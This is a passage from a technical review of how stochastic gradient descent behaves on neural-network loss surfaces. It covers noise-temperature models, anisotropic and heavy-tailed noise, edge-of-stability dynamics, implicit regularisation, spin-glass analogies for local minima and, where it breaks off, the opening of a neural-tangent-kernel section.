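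In the two-example model from the first section, step size can have a large effect even when η/B is fixed. The floor is 0.026 at η = 0.1 and B = 1. With examples drawn with replacement, multiplying both η and B by 10 raises the floor to 0.05, and multiplying both by 19 raises it to 0.5. Beyond a factor of 20, the run diverges.

### When the noise is unequal

Smith and Le acknowledge that minibatch noise is not equally strong in all directions and that it changes with the weights. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, worked out what follows from this. Write τ for η/(2B), and define a potential Φ so that the stationary density of SGD is proportional to exp(−Φ/τ). They prove that Φ matches the loss, up to scale, only if the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point. In general, training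 drives the distribution of weights towards the minimum of

E[Φ] − τ × entropy,

where the entropy is larger the more the distribution spreads out. SGD is therefore minimising something, but not the loss whose gradient it follows.

A one-parameter example shows how this can widen the gap. Suppose the barrier between two minima is 0.03 above A and 0.02 above B, so A is again 0.01 deeper. Let the gradient noise have variance 2 on A's side and 1 on B's side. The stronger noise makes it easier to climb out of A. Dividing each climb by the local variance gives the depths in Φ, which are 0.015 for A and 0.02 for B, so B is now the deeper minimum. Lowering the learning rate increases the share of time spent in B, since the ratio of time in B to time in A grows roughly as exp(0.005/τ). Slow enough cooling therefore leads to B, whereas with equal noise it would lead to the global minimum, A.

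Unequal noise can also make the weights circulate. Φ may not account for all of the gradient, and the remaining force pushes the weights along contours of equal stationary density. Chaudhari and Soatto assume that a unique stationary distribution exists and that this force has zero divergence, meaning it neither gathers nor disperses the weights. They conclude that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops, and that its most likely locations differ from the points where the gradient of the loss is zero.

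Circulation does not have to raise the loss. One example is a quadratic valley with curvatures 1 and 3, where the noise has equal variance in the two directions and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Solving the equation of Mandt and colleagues for this case gives an average drift that circles the minimum about once every 6.5 units of time, or 65 steps at η = 0.1. Yet the average excess loss is η tr(C)/(4B), the same as without the correlation.

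Chaudhari and Soatto also give a two-parameter example in which the weights circle a saddle point between two wells. This would be a much more serious failure, but the example does not show that SGD can behave this way, because the force in it is not the slope of any loss. They use equal noise in both directions and build the rotation directly into the force. By their own theorem, a force that was the slope of a loss would not rotate under equal noise.

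After finding that the noise in their networks was much stronger in some directions than in others, they also looked for loops experimentally. They trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 passes through the data. The weights' movement had slow, repeating components, the weights stayed correlated over long periods, and the full gradient shrank by only about a factor of three. This is good evidence against simple Brownian motion around a minimum, but weaker evidence for loops, because slow movement along nearly flat directions would also produce long correlations.

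### A Bayesian posterior limited by what SGD can reach

The formulas for two basins and for a quadratic valley also assume that every direction is curved. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, drop this assumption. They describe late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the pores are the regions of low loss. They combine the learning coefficient λ with a second number, the spectral dimension d_s, which describes how quickly SGD spreads into the low-loss volume around a solution. With a friction constant set to one, their effective temperature in a region is

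T = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s),

where ξ is the length scale over which they average the motion.

Within such a region, the stationary density is proportional to exp(−L/T). Raising it to the power nT gives exp(−nL), which is the Bayesian likelihood, and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. SGD therefore samples a tempered posterior, meaning one at a different temperature, which depends on how easily SGD moves within the region. SGD may rarely visit regions of high posterior probability because it cannot easily reach them.

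The result applies to plain SGD with large batches and a small learning rate, not to adaptive methods such as Adam. It also requires that the learning coefficient be roughly constant across the region, that a single number be enough to describe the noise in all directions, and that SGD have an approximate steady state there. Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that no steady state exists in an unbounded space if even a small component of the weights' movement remains proportional to time.

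The condition on the noise is the hardest to accept. The proof makes η/B so small that the noise almost vanishes, and so does the absolute difference in noise between directions. But Φ differs from the loss because of the ratio of the noise in different directions, which a smaller η/B doesn't change.

In the main test of the posterior, they trained 500 small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, discarded the runs that had not converged, and grouped the solutions into clusters. After the correction for temperature, the share of SGD solutions in each cluster almost exactly matched an approximate posterior, with a KL divergence of 0.009 (zero would be a perfect match). But they chose ξ by comparing how well different values fitted, and they started the posterior sampler from solutions that SGD had found. Each training run also lasted only 800 steps at a learning rate of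 0.01. SGD would not have settled in that time along directions with curvature well below 0.1, so the share of runs in each cluster may depend as much on the starting points as on any steady state.

The temperature formula is also hard to use for prediction. For a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on small images, the reported values λ = 72.05 and d_s = 0.57 make the exponent about −251, so changing ξ by 1 per cent would change the temperature about twelvefold. Even with an accurate temperature, the theory would describe only how SGD spreads out within a region, whose lowest loss could still be far above L*.

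## Where real minibatch noise and large steps depart from the temperature model

The formula T = ησ₁²/(2B) assumes that gradient noise is Gaussian, that it has the same strength in every direction and at every point, and that the steps are small enough to approximate continuous motion. Real training violates all of these assumptions to some degree. Some departures leave SGD at a higher loss than the temperature model predicts, while others help it reach a lower one or affect only which of several equally good minima it ends in.

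### Noise that is stronger in steep directions

Minibatch noise is strongest where the loss is most curved. Earlier theory often took the noise covariance C to be proportional to the Hessian H. For cross-entropy, this holds if the network's predicted probabilities match the true probabilities of the labels. However, *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) points out that each training example has one fixed label. To match it perfectly, the network would have to give that label a probability of one, which is impossible with finite weights.

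Zhang and colleagues derive a different relation between the noise covariance C and the Hessian H. H is the average of the Hessians of the single examples, while C is roughly proportional to the average of their squares, so examples with unusually high curvature count for more in the noise than in the Hessian. To test this, they trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared noise with curvature along the 200 to 1,500 steepest directions of one layer. The noise variance grew as the curvature to a power γ, which ranged from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy and from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared error. With cross-entropy, the examples with the highest curvature were also the best aligned with the steep directions of the overall loss. When they replaced the largest curvature of each such example with the average, γ fell towards 1.

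Within a quadratic valley the noise floor is still η tr(C)/(4B), but it can be low even in a network with a million parameters, partly because some directions have much less noise than others. Suppose the k-th steepest direction has 1/k of the largest curvature. If the noise were equal in every direction, a million directions would contribute a million times as much to the floor as the steepest one alone. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature, they contribute only 14 times as much, and if it is proportional to curvature raised to the power γ = 1.5, only 2.6 times.

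Unequal noise can also change which minimum SGD reaches, because it makes sharp minima easier to leave. If the escape time from a one-dimensional valley is e²⁰, the escape time from a valley twice as curved, behind a barrier of the same height, is e¹⁰ when noise variance is proportional to curvature. It is about e^7.6 when the variance grows as curvature to the power γ = 1.4. SGD would then favour the flatter valley even if the sharper one were somewhat deeper. This is an extrapolation, because the exponents were measured across directions at a single solution, not across different minima.

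### Noise that fades as the loss falls

The temperature model also keeps the noise constant while the loss falls. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2022), in *Power-Law Escape Rate of SGD*, show why this is wrong for squared error. The gradient on one example is the network's error on it times the gradient of the network's output, so the squared gradient is proportional to the example's loss. If the loss on an example is unrelated to how strongly its output responds to the weights, averaging over examples gives a noise covariance near a minimum of about

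(2L(θ)/B) H.

In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the noise variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on, because the output's sensitivity to the weights was still changing then.

With this covariance, the stochastic differential equation for SGD becomes

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2ηL(θ)H/B) dW.

Now measure time with a clock τ that runs at a rate proportional to the loss, so that dτ = L dt. The gradient term becomes −(∇L/L) dτ, which is −∇(log L) dτ, and the factor of L disappears from the noise. On this clock, SGD is Langevin dynamics on the logarithm of the loss, with temperature ηh/B in a direction of curvature h. What matters for escape is then the ratio between the loss at the saddle, L_s, and the loss at the minimum, L_m. The escape time grows as

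(L_s/L_m)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where n is the number of steep directions and h is the curvature along the escape path.

Escape under this law can be far faster than the constant-noise law predicts. Let n = 2 and B/(ηh) = 10, and let the saddle have ten times the loss of the minimum. The escape time then grows by a factor of 10¹⁰. If the noise stayed as weak as it is at the minimum, the factor would be e⁹⁰, or about 10³⁹, but the noise gets stronger as the loss rises. The escape time is a power law only in the loss ratio. It still grows exponentially in 1/η as the learning rate goes to zero, because B/η is in the exponent.

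Because the noise fades as the loss falls, minima with low loss are also harder to escape than minima with high loss. With the same n and B/(ηh), a barrier 0.1 above a minimum of loss 0.1 slows escape by a factor of about 1,000, while the same barrier above a minimum of loss 0.001 slows it by about 10²⁰. At a minimum with zero loss there is no noise, so SGD never leaves.

The noise floor changes too. In a quadratic valley with n directions of curvature h, putting the new covariance into the floor formula gives an average excess loss E above the bottom of the valley that satisfies

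E = q(L_m + E), with q = nηh/(2B).

Solving for the average excess loss gives E = L_m q/(1 − q), where L_m is the loss at the minimum. At q = 0.1, the excess is about 11 per cent of L_m. If L_m is zero, so is the excess, but if L_m is positive, the excess grows without limit as q approaches 1.

Mori and colleagues derive a closely related stability limit, in which SGD cannot stay at a minimum if the learning rate exceeds 2B/((n − 2)h), where h is now the largest curvature. They tested this by training a network, then switching to batches of 8 and slowly raising the learning rate. The predicted limit is 0.10 for a solution with n of about 20 and a largest curvature of 8.5, and 0.033 for one with n of about 28 and a largest curvature of 18.4. In both cases the loss began to jump when the learning rate was fairly close to the predicted limit.

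Their evidence on escape times is less direct. They trained a network with ten hidden units to distinguish even digits from odd ones until its loss settled at about 0.035. They then restarted SGD with batches of 10 and measured how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds. The times followed power laws, with predicted exponents of about 7.0 at η = 0.01 and 3.5 at η = 0.015. But they had only roughly estimated n at 10, and they chose n = 9 because it fitted the data. The loss can also exceed a threshold without the network crossing into another valley.

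### Heavy-tailed noise

In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban argued that real gradient noise often produces very large steps, which Gaussian noise almost never does. They presented evidence that the variance of this noise may be infinite, in which case averaging over a batch would never make it Gaussian. SGD would then cross barriers in single long jumps. The time to escape a valley would depend on its width rather than the barrier's height, and would grow only as a power of 1/η.

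A 2021 paper, *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, disputes that the noise has infinite variance. It proves that the variance is finite for standard networks if the data have finite fourth moments, which is true of any finite training set. On this account, noise looks heavy-tailed when the batch is too small for the central limit theorem to apply. The noise departs from a Gaussian by at most an amount proportional to √(K/B), where B is the batch size and K is the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. If K is 100 times higher, the batch must be 100 times larger to guarantee the same limit.

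The paper also tests the noise on individual weights of AlexNet and ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and finds that more weights pass a test for Gaussian noise as the batch grows. The count is somewhat too high, because it includes weights whose noise was always zero. The proof shows that the variance is finite for a finite data set, but occasional jumps could still be large enough to matter at the batch sizes people use.

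The distribution of the weights can have heavy tails even when the noise is Gaussian. In the model of Mori and colleagues, the noise strengthens with the loss, so the stationary density in one dimension falls off as a power law, proportional to L(θ) to the power −(1 + B/(ηh)). In a linear regression, they measured exponents close to this prediction, except at the largest learning rate.

Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, worked out what heavy-tailed noise does when gradient clipping limits the length of each step to b. A run may then need several large jumps in quick succession to leave a valley. If it needs J jumps and the chance of a jump larger than x falls as x^(−α), the escape time grows roughly as

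1/η^(J(α − 1) + 1).

As η goes to zero, a long run spends almost all its time in the widest valleys, those with the largest J, regardless of their depth.

In a one-dimensional simulation, Wang and Rhee used α = 1.2, b = 0.5 and η = 0.001 on a loss with four minima. Two of the minima are 0.21 from the edge of their valleys, so SGD can leave in one jump, while the other two are more than 0.6 from the edge, so leaving takes two jumps. They scaled the noise down by a factor of 10, so the chance p that a single noise value exceeds 1/η is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Up to constants that depend on the shape of the valleys, the predicted escape time is 1/p, or about 60,000 steps, for the narrow valleys and η/p², or about 4 million steps, for the wide ones. Over ten runs of 10 million steps, SGD spent almost all its time in the wide valleys.

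In this landscape the wide valleys are shallower than the narrow ones. Evaluating the loss function at the four minima gives about −0.66 and −0.52 for the narrow valleys, and −0.40 and −0.33 for the wide ones. Clipped heavy-tailed SGD settled in the wide valleys, so it ended at least 0.26 above the global minimum. Runs with Gaussian noise started in the valley with loss −0.52 and stayed there. This is expected, because a barrier of 0.52 and a temperature of 0.0005 give an escape time of about e^1,000. Heavy-tailed noise makes the search much faster, but with clipping the search can end at a higher loss.

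Wang and Rhee added heavy-tailed noise deliberately, and they say it is debated whether such noise arises naturally in deep learning. They trained a VGG11 image network on photographs of house numbers. Adding the noise and clipping to the training method raised test accuracy from 85.9 to 88.3 per cent and reduced the average change in loss when the weights were perturbed from 0.041 to 0.002. Clipping alone made little difference, and heavy-tailed noise without clipping cut accuracy to 31 per cent. These results support the prediction that the method finds flatter solutions, but test accuracy and flatness do not measure how close the training loss came to L*.

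### The edge of stability

Full-batch gradient descent diverges in a quadratic valley whose curvature is above 2/η, as in the one-dimensional model of the first section.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that in full-batch training, the largest curvature typically rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers just above that value (about 20 for η = 0.1). From then on, the loss goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling over long ones. Full-batch training has no minibatch noise, so a temperature derived from that noise cannot account for this behavior.

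The oscillation limits itself by pushing the weights towards lower curvature. Let S be the largest curvature and s² the variance of the oscillation along that direction. Expanding the gradient around the centre of the oscillation and averaging gives

∇L + (s²/2)∇S.

When S is above 2/η, the oscillation grows and the second term pushes S down. Once S falls below 2/η, the oscillation dies away and S can rise again. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) turns this balance into a differential equation for the smoothed path of training, which accurately predicted the long-run path of neural networks in experiments.

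Large steps raise the loss in two ways. First, the weights oscillate, and the average loss exceeds the loss at the centre of the oscillation by s²S/2, where s is the typical displacement and S is the sharpness. When S = 2/η, where η is the learning rate, this excess is s²/η. With η = 0.1 and s = 0.03, the excess is 0.009, and lowering the learning rate removes it. The second effect is more lasting: gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum sharper than 2/η, even if that minimum is the global one. Training also slows down, because the push against curvature cancels the part of each step that would have increased curvature.

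Minibatch training becomes unstable at smaller step sizes than full-batch training. In the first section's interpolation example, the two training examples had curvatures of 0.5 and 1.5 and shared a minimum at zero. Full-batch descent is stable there up to η = 2. With one example per step, the average of x² is multiplied by 1 − 2η + 1.25η² at each step, so it shrinks only for η below 1.6. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that in minibatch training, the curvature of each minibatch's loss along its own gradient, averaged over minibatches, hovers near 2/η. The largest curvature of the full loss stays lower, which fits the common observation that small batches lead to flatter solutions.

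Large steps can even make SGD converge to a point that full-batch descent would leave. Suppose two examples have curvatures of 0.9 and −1.1 at x = 0. The average curvature is −0.1, so x = 0 is a local maximum of the loss. At η = 1, full-batch descent multiplies x by 1.1 per step and moves away. SGD multiplies x by 0.1 or 2.1, depending on the example, so one step on each shrinks x to 21 per cent of its value, and in the long run SGD converges to the maximum. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) describes this kind of failure, as well as landscapes in which SGD is arbitrarily slow to escape, however one tunes the learning rate.

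### When the stochastic differential equation still holds

Continuous-time models can still be useful for practical training despite these failures. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations* (2021), Li, Malladi and Arora tested the stochastic differential equation without taking impossibly small steps. Their method divides the learning rate by a number l and combines pairs of minibatch gradients to make the noise variance l times larger, which keeps the noise per unit of time the same as in SGD. At l = 1 the method is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it converges to the stochastic differential equation. If the results hardly change as l increases, the finite step size was not important.

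On common image networks, they found that the equation could capture both the training and test behaviour of SGD. This supports using the equation with its full noise covariance, which varies with direction and with the weights, but not replacing that covariance with a single temperature.

Li and colleagues also derived a condition that must hold for the equation, and for the rule that only η/B matters. It depends on how strong the noise is compared with the full gradient. To see why, multiply η and B by κ. For the same number of examples, the squared lengths of the steps now add up to

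κη²‖∇L‖² + η² tr(C)/B

for each step of the original run. The noise term does not depend on κ, but the gradient term grows with it. The two runs can match only while κ‖∇L‖² is small compared with tr(C)/B. This helps explain why Jastrzębski and colleagues saw the equivalence fail when they scaled both settings too far.

### The loss that finite steps minimise

Even when steps are small enough for SGD to be stable, their finite size slightly changes what it minimises. Suppose SGD goes through m minibatches in random order. Let gᵢ and Hᵢ be the gradient and Hessian of minibatch i at the start of the pass. If minibatch j comes before i, the step on j has already moved the weights by −ηgⱼ, so the gradient on i is about gᵢ − ηHᵢgⱼ. Since j comes first half the time, the average movement over the pass is, to second order in η,

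−η Σ gᵢ + (η²/2) Σ Hᵢgⱼ, summing the second term over all pairs with i ≠ j.

Following the slope of L continuously for the same time would give the same expression, except that the second sum would include the terms with i = j. SGD lacks them because no minibatch comes before itself. As Hᵢgᵢ is half the gradient of ‖gᵢ‖², leaving these terms out has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss. On average, SGD therefore follows the slope of

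F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) × (average of ‖gᵢ‖² over minibatches).

The penalty pushes training toward parameters where the minibatch gradients are small. At a minimum of L the full gradient is zero, so only the variance of the gradient noise contributes to the penalty.

Suppose a one-parameter model has two training examples, with losses 0.75(x − 1)² and 0.25(x + 1)². The average loss has its minimum at x = 0.5. At η = 0.1, F has its minimum at 0.518, and SGD's average position at the end of each pass is 0.519. This shift raises the loss by only 0.0002. If SGD instead draws each example independently, its average position stays at exactly 0.5, but the noise floor is 0.015.

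The penalty matters more when many parameter settings share the lowest loss, because it then selects among them. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* that whether it selects flat minima, as many researchers expected, depends on the noise in the labels. They solve the problem exactly for linear networks of any depth, measuring sharpness by the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures).

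The smallest interesting case has two layers, W₁ and W₂, and two outputs. Suppose the inputs have unit variance and each output should equal the matching input. If W₂ has a₁ and a₂ on its diagonal and W₁ has 1/a₁ and 1/a₂, the network is correct whatever the values of a₁ and a₂, and the loss is the same for all of them. The sharpness is

2(a₁² + a₂² + 1/a₁² + 1/a₂²),

which has its lowest value, 8, when both are 1. If the label noise has variances v₁ and v₂ on the two outputs, the average squared gradient on one example is

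(v₁ + v₂)(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²) + 2(v₁a₁² + v₂a₂²).

When v₁ = v₂ = v, the penalty is v times the sharpness, so it is lowest at the flattest solution. When v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 100, it is lowest at a₁² ≈ 7.1 and a₂² ≈ 0.71, where the sharpness is 18.7. Making a₁ large reduces the gradient noise in W₂ and adds little to the noise in W₁, because the first output's labels are nearly noiseless. If v₂ is 10,000 instead, the sharpness where the penalty is lowest is 146, or 18 times the minimum.

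In this model, when η is very small, the penalty changes which minimum SGD selects without raising the loss. Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks, including transformers, where training ended in sharper solutions as the label noise became more unequal. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched to full-batch gradient descent, as expected if minibatch noise causes it. They suggest something similar may happen in language models, since the next word is easy to predict in some places and very uncertain in others.

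The theory covers only small, stable steps, so it cannot explain the edge of stability. It does not settle what happens at larger learning rates, where the preference for sharp solutions could well disappear.

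## The spin-glass model of the loss surface

The spin-glass model estimates how far a typical local minimum of the loss lies above the global one. Theories of gradient noise don't estimate this distance, though they help predict which minimum SGD ends in. The model comes from the physics of spin glasses, a class of disordered magnets. Under strong assumptions, the loss of a large network has the same mathematical form as the energy of a spin glass, and nearly all of its local minima lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum.

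### What a spin glass is

In iron, the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms, called spins, tend to line up. Subag (2026) recounts in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* that physicists in the early 1970s found disordered alloys that behaved like no known type of magnet. They modelled these alloys with random interactions, so that some pairs of spins lower the energy by aligning and others by pointing in opposite directions. No arrangement of the spins minimises the energy of every interaction at once, so the energy landscape is complicated and has many minima.

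In the spherical three-spin model, the spins are N real numbers x₁, …, x_N whose squares add up to N. The energy is

E(x) = (1/N) Σ Jᵢⱼₖ xᵢxⱼxₖ,

where the sum runs over all i, j and k from 1 to N. The couplings Jᵢⱼₖ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution and stay fixed afterwards, much as a data set stays fixed during training. The p-spin model multiplies p spins in each term instead of three. At a random x the energy per spin is close to zero, while the lowest energy per spin, called the ground-state energy, is a negative number that hardly depends on N when N is large.

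### From a ReLU network to a spin glass

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) connected the loss surface of a fully connected ReLU network with one output and H layers of weights to the spin-glass model. Because a ReLU neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero, the network's output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its input value and the H weights along it if all its neurons are active, and nothing otherwise.

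This much is exact, and each term already contains a product of H weights, like a term of the H-spin energy. To get the spin-glass energy itself, Choromanska and colleagues assume that:

- the input values on different paths are independent Gaussian variables, even when the paths start at the same pixel;
- every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs;
- the network has only Λ distinct weights, where Λ is the H-th root of the number of paths, and every product of H of them occurs about equally often;
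- the squares of the weights have a fixed sum;
- for the hinge loss, which is zero once the network classifies an example with enough margin, whether an example still adds to the loss is independent of the network's output.

Averaging over which paths are active then gives the energy of an H-spin glass with Λ spins, up to constants.

These assumptions are very strong. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons has a million paths, so Λ is 100. The mapping replaces its 100 input values with a million independent ones, and its 20,100 weights with 100. Choromanska and colleagues cite evidence that up to 95 per cent of a large network's weights are redundant, but the mapping requires 99.5 per cent of this network's weights to be redundant.

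They themselves call the assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether some of them could be dropped. According to Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, they singled out two as unrealistic. One implies that paths do not share inputs, and the other that the data do not affect which paths are active. Kawaguchi adds that the labels do not appear in the final formula, so the loss surface would be the same whatever the network was supposed to learn. This is a serious problem for estimating the gap, because the labels help determine whether the network can fit every example and so whether L* is zero.

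Kawaguchi kept only the assumptions about path activity and used the squared error. The averaged loss then behaves like that of a deep linear network, in which he proved that every local minimum is global. Changing the assumptions changed the answer from many local minima slightly above L* to none above it. Neither answer holds for ReLU networks in general, since some small ones provably have bad local minima. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) extended the spin-glass calculation beyond ReLU in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, but they too describe the original assumptions as very strong.

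### The band of local minima

Local minima of the three-spin model lie low because its curvature depends on its energy. At a point of zero slope with energy u per spin, the curvatures form a semicircular distribution running from

−3u − 2√6 to −3u + 2√6.

At u = 0, half of the curvatures are negative, so the point is a saddle with very many ways down. At u = −1 about 14 per cent are still negative. The last of them disappear at

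u = −2√(2/3) ≈ −1.633,

which is the threshold energy. For general p it is −2√((p − 1)/p). Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, proved that the probability of finding any local minimum a fixed distance above the threshold falls at least as fast as exp(−cN²), for some positive c.

They also calculated how many local minima to expect below the threshold. The average number with energy below u per spin grows as exp(NΘ(u)), where for three spins

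Θ(u) = ½ log 2 − u²/8 − ¾ ∫ √(z² − 8/3) dz,

with the integral running from u up to the threshold. Solving Θ(u) = 0 gives u ≈ −1.657. Below this energy the average number of minima tends to zero, so the ground state cannot be lower. It could still be higher if a few unusual draws of the couplings accounted for most of the average. Subag describes a later proof that rules this out for every p from 3 upwards, by showing that the number of critical points in the band is usually close to its average.

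The band therefore runs from −1.657 to −1.633, and its width of 0.024 is just under 1.5 per cent of the ground-state energy. (Many physics papers scale the energy differently and give these values as about −1.172 and −1.155.) Most of the minima are near the top of the band. With N = 10,000, there are on the order of e¹³² local minima, but only about e⁴³ below −1.65.

In the spin-glass theorem, the band's width per spin stays the same as N grows, while the chance of finding minima outside the band falls exponentially. Some later papers, such as *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024), instead describe the band itself as exponentially narrow.

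The band is also much wider for deeper networks, since p is the number of layers of weights. The same formulas give a width of 3.5 per cent of the ground-state energy for p = 4 and 11 per cent for p = 10. These percentages are fractions of the whole descent from a random start, not of L*. Choromanska and colleagues set up one of their losses, the absolute error, so that the best possible output has zero loss. With that loss, a three-layer network at the threshold would have 1.5 per cent of its initial loss left, and a ten-layer network would have 11 per cent.

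### Where descent stops

The number of minima at each height does not determine which ones training reaches. Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan worked out which ones descent approaches in the pure p-spin model in 1993. As Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Comparing Dynamics*, descent from a random start, with or without some thermal noise, approaches the highest and widest minima without crossing barriers, even though deeper minima exist. It slows down because fewer and fewer directions lead downhill, and those that remain are nearly flat.

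At very low temperature, a large three-spin system gets about 98.5 per cent of the way from its starting energy to the ground state and stalls near −1.633 per spin. Going lower requires crossing barriers, which takes a time exponential in N. Auffinger and colleagues' formula for saddles with a single downhill direction gives an energy of about −1.653 per spin for the lowest one. The barrier around the global minimum is therefore at least 0.004 per spin, or 4,000 for a million spins.

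The energy of a mixed model combines terms with different numbers of spins. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) maps networks with shortcut connections to such a model because their paths have different lengths. In a mixed model, unlike a pure one, the energy alone does not determine the curvature, so there is no single energy at which downhill directions run out. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi reported in 2020 that gradient descent in a mixed model can end below the usual threshold if it starts from a state that has already cooled somewhat. The final energy then depends on the starting point, so the pure model's single threshold cannot describe it.

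### Experiments on small image networks

Choromanska and colleagues compared SGD on simulated spin glasses with SGD on real networks. For spin glasses of 25 to 500 spins, they ran SGD from 1,000 random starts at each size. Small systems often ended in poor minima, but as the systems grew, their final energies clustered more tightly around the threshold.

They also trained 1,000 networks with a single hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Here too, the final losses varied less from run to run in larger networks, even after rescaling to make different sizes comparable. For the smaller networks, they computed the Hessian at the end of training and found that the solutions were either minima or saddles with only around 1 per cent of their curvatures negative.

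This result supports the claim that SGD in large networks avoids high saddles and gives consistent results, but it is weak evidence for the band itself. The distributions show loss on test images, not training images, and nobody knew L* for these networks, so the runs could all have ended equally far above it. The networks also had only one hidden layer, and so two layers of weights, which corresponds to p = 2. Auffinger and colleagues call that case trivial because the energy is then a quadratic form on a sphere. Its only local minima are two opposite points, both at the lowest energy, so the model predicts no band of higher minima for the networks in the experiment.

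Choromanska and colleagues also argue that finding the global minimum has little practical use. They point to the correlation between training and test loss across runs, which fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500. But the training losses of large networks differed little between runs, and a narrow range of values lowers a correlation by itself. A much lower training loss could still clearly raise or lower test loss.

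### Training compared with glassy relaxation

Baity-Jesi and colleagues tested the analogy more directly by comparing how networks and spin glasses move over time. They trained four networks, ranging from one with a single very wide hidden layer to a ResNet-18, on standard image sets at a constant learning rate. At various times they recorded the weights and measured how far the weights moved afterwards.

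A glass relaxing at low temperature ages, meaning that the longer it has been relaxing, the longer it takes to move a given distance. The networks also aged while their loss was falling, but stopped once it neared zero. From then on, the weights' movement, divided by the strength of the gradient noise, no longer depended on how long training had lasted, although the ResNet-18 runs were too short to show this fully. The weights were diffusing along the bottom of the landscape. The three-spin glass never reaches the bottom on comparable time scales, and keeps ageing as its energy approaches the threshold.

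Ageing is poor evidence of bad local minima, because it appeared even in the very wide network, which closely resembles one that provably has no barriers when wide enough. The speed of the descent is also hard to interpret. The networks' loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and *Universal activated aging and weak ergodicity breaking in spin and structural glasses* (2025) finds logarithmic decay in glasses that relax by crossing barriers. But Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the networks' slowdown to a growing number of flat directions.

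Baity-Jesi and colleagues then cut the wide network to ten hidden neurons and trained it on CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off well above zero, and the weights moved as in a glass, pausing for a long time before moving further. They conjecture that overparameterised networks are in an easy phase, where bad minima do not matter, and underparameterised networks are in a hard phase, where training gets stuck.

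The ten-neuron result does not show how large the gap is. A network that small cannot fit all of CIFAR-10, so L* is above zero and some or most of the remaining loss may be unavoidable. Noise from the constant learning rate could also account for part of it. Baity-Jesi and colleagues leave open whether a much longer run would find better minima.

Later experiments mostly support the role of overparameterisation but suggest a weaker resemblance to a glass. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) reports persistent ageing in underparameterised recurrent networks and interrupted ageing in overparameterised ones. Its ageing tests used single runs of two-layer networks. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Langevin dynamics. They saw ageing at low temperatures but,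 unlike in a glass, relaxation times did not diverge at any temperature above zero, and the weights did not stay trapped near one configuration before moving on.

The minima of the three-spin model also differ in shape from those of neural networks. At the model's ground state, every direction is curved, with curvatures from about 0.07 to 9.87. Even at the threshold, only about 0.2 per cent of directions have a curvature below 0.1. In the small overparameterised network that Jules and colleagues studied, fewer than a tenth of the directions were stiff.

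### What the model still supports

*Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) notes that researchers have more recently stopped deriving explicit links between networks and spin glasses. They now use them as test landscapes that are complicated enough to be interesting but simple enough to solve. Others study the equations of training directly, and *Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics* (2025) suggests that its new method for following slow relaxation could be applied to SGD in simple networks.

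In the spin-glass model, simple descent can get most of the way to the global minimum despite exponentially many local minima, because in high dimensions almost every critical point far above the minimum is a saddle. Descent can also stall above the global minimum without ever meeting a barrier. Both mechanisms could operate in real networks. But the 1.5 per cent gap is for a random cubic polynomial on a sphere, and there is no good reason to expect the same gap in a trained network. Overparameterised image classifiers can do better and reach almost zero training loss. Underparameterised networks, which on some accounts include most large language models, may resemble the spin-glass model more closely, but the direct evidence comes from very small networks whose global minimum nobody knows.

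## Bounds on the loss of very wide networks

The spin-glass model does not explain why overparameterised image classifiers reach almost zero training loss. Several proofs show that gradient descent reaches zero training loss when the width m, the number of neurons in each hidden layer, is large enough. These proofs track the network's outputs on the training examples instead of its weights. They differ mainly in how large m must be and in what they assume about noise.

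### The neural tangent kernel

Let rᵢ be the network's output on training example i minus the label, and let the loss be L = (1/2n) Σ rᵢ². If the weights follow the slope of L in continuous time, the errors change as

drᵢ/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼrⱼ.

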